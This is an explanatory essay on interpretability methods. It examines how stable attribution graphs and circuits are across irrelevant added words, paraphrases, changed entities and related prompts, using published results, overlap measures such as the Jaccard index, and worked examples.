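Another reply appears in the comments on the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. One commenter had pointed out that a random network can perform well on vision tasks if the right parts are switched off. Someone answered that searching through enough random bits of metal will eventually turn up a usable screw, but that screws are still informative about their purpose.

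The more a method searches, the more likely it is to find apparent structure by chance, so finding such structure is weaker evidence that the model learned it. Influence ranking involves little searching, because it does not look for a subgraph that produces the right answer. Training a dictionary involves a great deal, because it adjusts millions of parameters until a few features at a time reproduce the activations. The concern therefore applies mainly to the graph's nodes, which are the dictionary's features.

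### Graphs of a random model

Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues, whose experiments had the most troubling results, tested SAEs and their scores but did not trace graphs. Friedman and Song compared whole graphs but changed only a few weights. Nobody seems to have published the direct test, which would be to randomize a model, train transcoders on it with the usual recipe, and trace attribution graphs for ordinary prompts.

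Heap and colleagues' results suggest that most nodes in a random model's graph would have clear labels, and that nearly all the labels would be single words. When a trained model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its graph has a "Texas" step between the prompt and the answer. A random model's graph would probably run from "Dallas" through several "Dallas" features to an arbitrary next token. Researchers could quantify the difference by measuring the token entropy of the most influential nodes. Comparing two random models, each with its own transcoders, would show how much of any similarity between graphs comes from the text alone. Separately trained dictionaries have no features in common by construction, so researchers would have to match features by the texts that activate them.

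A version that takes less compute uses MLP neurons in place of transcoder features, as Arora and colleagues did. Randomizing the model then randomizes the units too, so no dictionary trained on the original model is left to fit the randomized one badly. The comparison would need no training, so researchers could run it on as many random models as the p-value requires, though the steps would be harder to interpret.

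If graphs from random models contained multi-step paths as readable as the one through "Texas", attribution graphs would have a version of the fault that Adebayo and colleagues found in saliency maps. It would be more misleading in attribution graphs, because a chain of labeled steps is more persuasive than the outline of a bird in a saliency map.

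## What tests across paraphrases and similar prompts have shown

An attribution graph covers only one prompt, but someone who sees a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" will usually conclude that the model answers other questions about state capitals the same way. To check this, researchers have to trace other prompts and compare the graphs. How similar the graphs should be depends on what changed in the prompt. Adding an irrelevant word should barely change the graph. A paraphrase should change how the model processes the wording, but not the intermediate steps or the answer. A different city should change the answer and the steps that lead to it, and another prompt of the same kind may share little with the first except the task.

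### An irrelevant word

Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt PerturbAItions*, added one word to the end of 900 questions from three standard tests, which cover elementary science (ARC-Easy), arithmetic (GSM8K) and academic subjects (MMLU). Some words were polite, such as "please", some were random, such as "banana", and the rest were negative words and insults of increasing strength. The researchers traced attribution graphs on three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

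For each question, they measured how much each feature node's activation varied across the added words. They called the least variable quarter of nodes "core" and the most variable quarter "variant", and compared both with random nodes.

| Nodes | Average change in activation | Average change in influence |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 41% | 40% |
| Random | 122% | 45% |
| Variant | 202% | 49% |

The researchers chose the groups by activation alone, so the activation column mostly reflects that choice. For the same reason, they treat the influence column as separate evidence. But every edge out of a node contains the node's activation as a factor, so a node with a more variable activation will tend to have a more variable influence too. Even so, the groups differ surprisingly little, and on MMLU the variant nodes' influence changed less than the core nodes' influence.

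Percentages also exaggerate changes in nodes that start near zero. On ARC-Easy, the variant nodes had an average activation of 0.051 without an added word, and the core nodes had 0.280. Adding a random word raised the variant nodes' average by 0.079 (155%) and lowered the core nodes' average by 0.090 (32%), so the core nodes changed slightly more in absolute terms.

The source of the activation changes is also unclear. A word added at the end cannot change any feature's activation on the question before it, because tokens do not attend to later ones. The changes must come from the added word and anything after it, from nodes entering or leaving the graph, or from the researchers' normalization of activations within each graph. An added word can, however, change an old node's influence by changing the paths from that node to the output.

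Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that the added words shift computation away from stable reasoning. The word "core" makes this sound better supported than it is, because they did not check what the core nodes do. A feature that responds to "the" or to a question mark would count as core if its activation stayed steady.

The experiment doesn't test fragility, because the output changed as well. Gemma-2-2B answered 24.4% of the questions correctly without an added word and 15.7% with a random word added. Llama-3.2-1B showed no significant drop, but it got only about 11% right without the added word, and a model can keep its accuracy while giving different answers. The setup also made the models unusually sensitive, because they had to answer with a single token. When they could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

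In the examples the researchers list, the most active feature usually matched the added word. Polite prompts activated features for "please" or "kindly", and "banana" activated a banana feature. Such features should be influential only if the added word affected the answer, which it apparently often did. The same data would be a proper test of fragility if it were limited to questions whose next-token probabilities barely changed.

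### Paraphrases

Paraphrases are harder to compare because a node is a feature at a particular token position. Putting "Please" at the start of a prompt moves every other token by one place, so two graphs could contain the same features in the same roles but share no nodes. Researchers have to ignore positions or match up the tokens before comparing the graphs.

Méloux and colleagues avoided this problem by studying circuits made of whole attention heads and MLPs, which exist at every position. Each circuit summarizes a dataset of prompts for one task. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researchers changed the dataset in three ways, found the circuit again and compared the edges. The table shows averages over GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Circuit error is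 the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| Change to the dataset | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same prompts | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Resampling draws prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so a typical resample repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37% of the originals. Oddly, this changed the circuits more than entirely new prompts did. The rows are also not fully comparable, because the researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, one of their three tasks. Still, it's evidently possible to reword a whole dataset without changing a circuit of large components very much.

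Several recent papers instead find a separate circuit for each prompt. One of them, *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), reports that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fall into two groups, one for each sentence template. The circuits overlap substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Random noise in the scores would not produce this split, because it would also separate prompts with the same template. The paper concludes that the model itself uses different circuits for the two templates.

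The rewordings that affect a circuit differ between models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) grouped IOI prompts by the similarity of their circuits. In GPT-2 small, the prompts grouped mainly by the order of the names, so those beginning "When Mary and John" separated from those beginning "When John and Mary". In Pythia-160M, name order had little effect, and the circuits grouped by the wording of the sentence. Gemma's circuits depended on finer details than name order or wording.

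Gradient estimation explains only part of such differences, because the exact effects that Méloux and colleagues measured on GPT-2 small also varied between prompts. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across prompts divided by the average) was about 0.5 for the exact effects and often above 1 for the gradient estimates.

So if an edge has an average effect of 1.0, its exact effect on any one prompt typically differs from that average by about 0.5. Over 100 independent prompts, the error in the average would shrink to about 0.05. An attribution graph isn't averaged over prompts, so even a perfect method could correctly show the same edge at 0.6 on one prompt and 1.4 on another.

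Nobody seems to have published the corresponding test for attribution graphs, which would measure how much the influential features overlap between true paraphrases that leave the output unchanged. Friedman and Song traced paraphrases, but only to check the effects of an edited fact. The existing synonym tests compare lists of active features rather than graphs.

### A different entity

Tests that keep the wording the same and change the subject have produced more evidence. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, 2025) groups the features of a graph by how they respond to a set of related prompts. One early test compared a graph about Dallas, whose answer is "Austin", with one about Oakland, whose answer is "Sacramento". Of 39 features from the Dallas graph, 25 carried over. In the 26-layer model, these 25 had an average layer of 6.3, and the other 14 had an average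 layer of 16.4.

A later revision of the paper covers 97 entities in four domains, with prompts such as "The author of the book featuring Holden Caulfield is". The table gives the average Jaccard index between the sets of features.

| Domain | All layers | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cities | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Books | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Products | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
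| Paintings | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

Birardi presents these as overlaps between different phrasings of a prompt. However, the averages cover 1,225, 210, 91 and 66 pairs, which are exactly the numbers of pairs that 50, 21, 14 and 12 entities can form (97 entities in total). The figures therefore appear to compare one entity with another. Read this way, they make sense, because the prompts within a domain share nearly all their words. The early features that respond to "capital" or "author" therefore recur, while the later features that promote a particular answer do not.

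All four overlaps were well above chance in a permutation test, which compares them with overlaps from shuffled data. This test is easy to pass when the prompts have nearly the same words.

How similar two graphs appear depends on the measure. The Dallas and Oakland graphs, which are more alike than those of most pairs of US cities, share 148 of the 265 features that appear in at least one of them, a Jaccard index of 0.56. But in the Dallas graph, the shared features have 63% of the total influence and the unshared ones only 22%, so the graphs are more similar than the count suggests.

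Labels can also hide similarity. Of the 148 shared features, 29 had different labels in the two graphs, and 15 of those were labeled "Say (Austin)" in one and "Say (Sacramento)" in the other. These features probably promote capitals in general, or something broader still, but someone who saw only the Dallas graph would think they were specific to Austin.

Birardi tested whether the labeled groups do what their names suggest by suppressing one entity's features, amplifying another's, and checking whether the model then gave the second entity's answer. The control used random features, matched in number to the entity features in each layer.

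| Domain | Labeled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| US cities | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 0.0% |

A second control chose features by influence alone and stopped when their total influence matched that of the labeled features. It succeeded for 4.2% of US pairs, compared with 72.8% for the labeled features. But the labeled features had an advantage, because Birardi kept the best result from seven combinations of groups for each pair. In an earlier experiment on the Dallas graph, the influence-based features succeeded for 63% to 82% of the other states when given the same groups and combinations, and for 2% to 12% without them. So the labels help, but some of the gap may come from having more attempts.

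Averaged over the four domains, changing only the features for the entity named in the prompt, such as Dallas, redirected the answer 4.8% of the time. Changing only the features for the intermediate concept, such as Texas, redirected it 28.5% of the time. If an explanation should keep any part when the prompt is reworded, it should keep this intermediate step.

### Other prompts of the same kind

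Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, compared graphs for prompts that share only a concept. Their graphs explain a linear probe's score instead of a next token. For toxicity, for example, the graph shows which features contributed to a prompt's score from a probe reading one of the model's middle or late layers. The other concepts were sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, with 100 prompts for each.

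Most of each graph differed from prompt to prompt, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Palit and colleagues conclude that many different circuits share one stable core.

Part of this result follows from how the features were selected. A feature that appears on only one or two prompts can't do much to predict scores across 100 of them, so the most predictive features were bound to be fairly common. The baseline is also low, because any one feature in a large dictionary is rarely active. If a random feature appeared in 3% of the graphs, a "core" feature appearing 6 to 21 times as often would be in 18% to 63% of them, so it could still be missing from most prompts.

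A feature can also recur for reasons unrelated to the concept. The most informative sentiment feature appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but it was about equally active on positive and negative film reviews, so it seems to respond to the type of text. Another feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts but in no graphs of prompts that only required recall. It responds to choices such as "formal or casual", which were common in the reasoning questions.

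(The paper also reports a Jaccard index of about 0.9, which is easy to misread. It compares graphs for adjacent layers on the same prompt, not graphs for different prompts.)

For each prompt, they traced one graph with the probe's score as the target and another with the next token as the target, then separately removed the features unique to each graph. Removing those found only in the next-token graph changed the token in 92% to 100% of cases and left the probe's score almost the same. Removing those found only in the probe's graph usually had the opposite effect. This is some evidence against the worry that influence, which ignores signs, ranks the same features first whatever the target. The evidence is limited because a probe that reads layer 14 can't depend on later layers, so the two graphs had to differ somewhat.

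Graphs sometimes differ because the model is using a different method to solve the problem. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers of one to eight digits, which gives 64 types of problem, one for each pair of lengths. For each type, Sun scored every connection between attention heads and MLPs by how much removing it changed performance, then compared the types by the rank correlation of their scores.

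At a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 types belonged to one family. At 0.6 there were about five families, including one for problems with a longer first number and one for problems with a longer second number. As the cutoff approached 1, every type became its own family. The number of "different circuits" therefore depends on a threshold, much as the size of a pruned graph does.

The division still seems to reflect the model's behavior. In some cases, accuracy differed by more than 20% depending on which of the two numbers came first. A model that had learned that order doesn't matter would not show this gap. If attribution graphs for 12,345 + 67 and 67 + 12,345 differed, they could accurately reflect that the model treats the two problems differently.

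*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) grouped prompts by their circuits without using task labels. Every group contained a single task, and many contained a single version of it, such as IOI prompts with three people instead of two. This variation between circuits is systematic, so researchers should not average it away as noise.

But low overlap does not prove that two prompts need different mechanisms. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two subnetworks of a model that both solved the IOI task with perfect accuracy but shared only 4.1% of their combined parts. They use this result to question the assumption that each behavior has one privileged mechanism.

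Attribution graphs are less exposed to this problem because influence ranking does not search for a subnetwork that can produce the answer on its own. Redundancy could still affect comparisons between prompts. If two routes can each produce the answer, a slight rewording might shift influence from one to the other, and pruning might then leave a different single route in each prompt's graph.

### Narrow features and grouping

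The size of the units also affects the overlap. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits of attention heads and MLPs with circuits of single neurons, on six tasks and five models. The circuits of attention heads and MLPs were highly consistent within a task but not specific to it. Removing the circuit for one task hurt accuracy about as much as removing the circuit for another. The neuron circuits were more specific but much less consistent.

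High overlap is easy to get with large units, because a model has only a few dozen MLPs and most tasks use many of them. Transcoder features are much smaller units, and even the twelve "during" prompts of Ameisen and colleagues had no active feature in common.

A simple calculation shows how far this can lower the score. Suppose a computation has many steps, and the dictionary has $K$ interchangeable features for each step, of which any prompt activates $r$ at random. Two prompts then share $r^2/K$ features per step on average, out of $2r - r^2/K$ that appear in at least one graph. The Jaccard index is approximately

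$$J = \frac{r^2/K}{2r - r^2/K} = \frac{r}{2K - r}$$

With two active features per step, this gives the following values.

| Features available per step | Jaccard index of features | Jaccard index of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The model performs the same steps on both prompts in every row. Real features do not activate at random, and two paraphrases are more alike than two arbitrary contexts, so actual overlaps should be higher. But a low score could result from either a changed mechanism or a finely divided dictionary.

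Grouping features with the same role addresses this. In the made-up example below, two paraphrases of the Dallas question lead to the same answer through partly different features.

| Feature | Group | Influence, first wording | Influence, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Dallas | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Texas, A | Texas | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Texas, B | Texas | 0.10 | 0 |
| Texas, C | Texas | 0 | 0.15 |
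| Say a capital, A | Say a capital | 0.20 | 0 |
| Say a capital, B | Say a capital | 0 | 0.20 |
| Say Austin | Say Austin | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First phrasing | First phrasing | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second phrasing | Second phrasing | 0 | 0.10 |

Only three of the nine features are in both graphs, a Jaccard index of 0.33. For groups, it is four out of six, or 0.67. One can also weight the index by influence:

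$$J_w = \frac{\sum_v \min(I_v, I'_v)}{\sum_v \max(I_v, I'_v)}$$

where $I_v$ and $I'_v$ are the influences of feature or group $v$ in the two graphs. The weighted index is 0.38 for features and 0.82 for groups. The same two graphs can therefore score anywhere from 0.33 to 0.82, depending on the measure.

Groups can also be too broad. If they were "city", "state", "say a capital", "say the answer" and "phrasing", the two graphs would match perfectly, but a graph for a prompt about Oakland would match them too. A grouped score is informative only if graphs for different entities score clearly lower under the same grouping. Researchers should also fix the groups before comparing the graphs, or they could merge features until the graphs matched.

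Automated grouping would help with that, but current methods use limited information. The pipeline in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) groups features without using their layers, token positions, or connections to each other. It could therefore merge a feature that detects "Texas" in the prompt with one that promotes "Texas" as the next word.

Two useful groupings of the same graph can overlap very little. For the Dallas graph, Birardi compared 22 features that a person picked with 458 that the automated method grouped. Even if all 22 were among the 458, the Jaccard index would be only 0.05. Yet amplifying features from the two sets redirected the model to "Austin" from a similar number of other states, 38 and 40 out of 49.

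### How much overlap to expect

How the prompt changes determines which parts of a correct explanation should stay the same and which should change. The first two rows of the table apply only when the next-token probabilities stay nearly the same.

| Change to the prompt | What should mostly stay | What should mostly change |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant word | Nearly all influential features | Features for the added word, which should have little influence |
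| A paraphrase | Intermediate concepts and features that promote the answer | Features for particular words and phrasings |
| A different entity | Features for the shared wording and the relation | The entity, the intermediate concept and the answer |
| Another prompt of the same kind | Steps that the task requires | Everything else |

When the entity in a prompt changes, feature overlap should be high in the early layers and low in the late ones, as Birardi found. Paraphrases should show the opposite pattern, because the wording changes but the model still has to produce the same answer. If paraphrases also showed the lowest overlap in the late layers, that would be a reason to suspect the dictionary or the pruning.

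No single stability threshold works for every graph. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring a Jaccard index of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable. That may be reasonable for attention heads and MLPs, but a correct graph of narrow features could easily score lower. A circuit of large components could also reach 0.8 without being specific to the task.

A better minimum for the overlap between paraphrases is the overlap between prompts about different entities, measured with the same model and dictionary. In Birardi's graphs, prompts about different US cities had an average overlap of 0.47. If two paraphrases about Dallas also scored 0.47, the comparison would provide no evidence that the graph had captured anything about Dallas beyond the wording of the question. Paraphrases should score clearly higher than this minimum, especially for the intermediate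 concept and the answer.

The maximum should not be 1 either, since even exact effects vary between prompts. The intervention described earlier, removing the "Texas" directions on both prompts, would show how much variation is justified. If it lowers the logit of "Austin" by 4.0 with one wording and by 2.0 with the other, the group's influence should fall as well, and a graph that showed no change would miss this difference. If the effects were 4.0 and 3.8 but the group's influence fell from 0.30 to 0.05, the graph would have changed far more than the model did.
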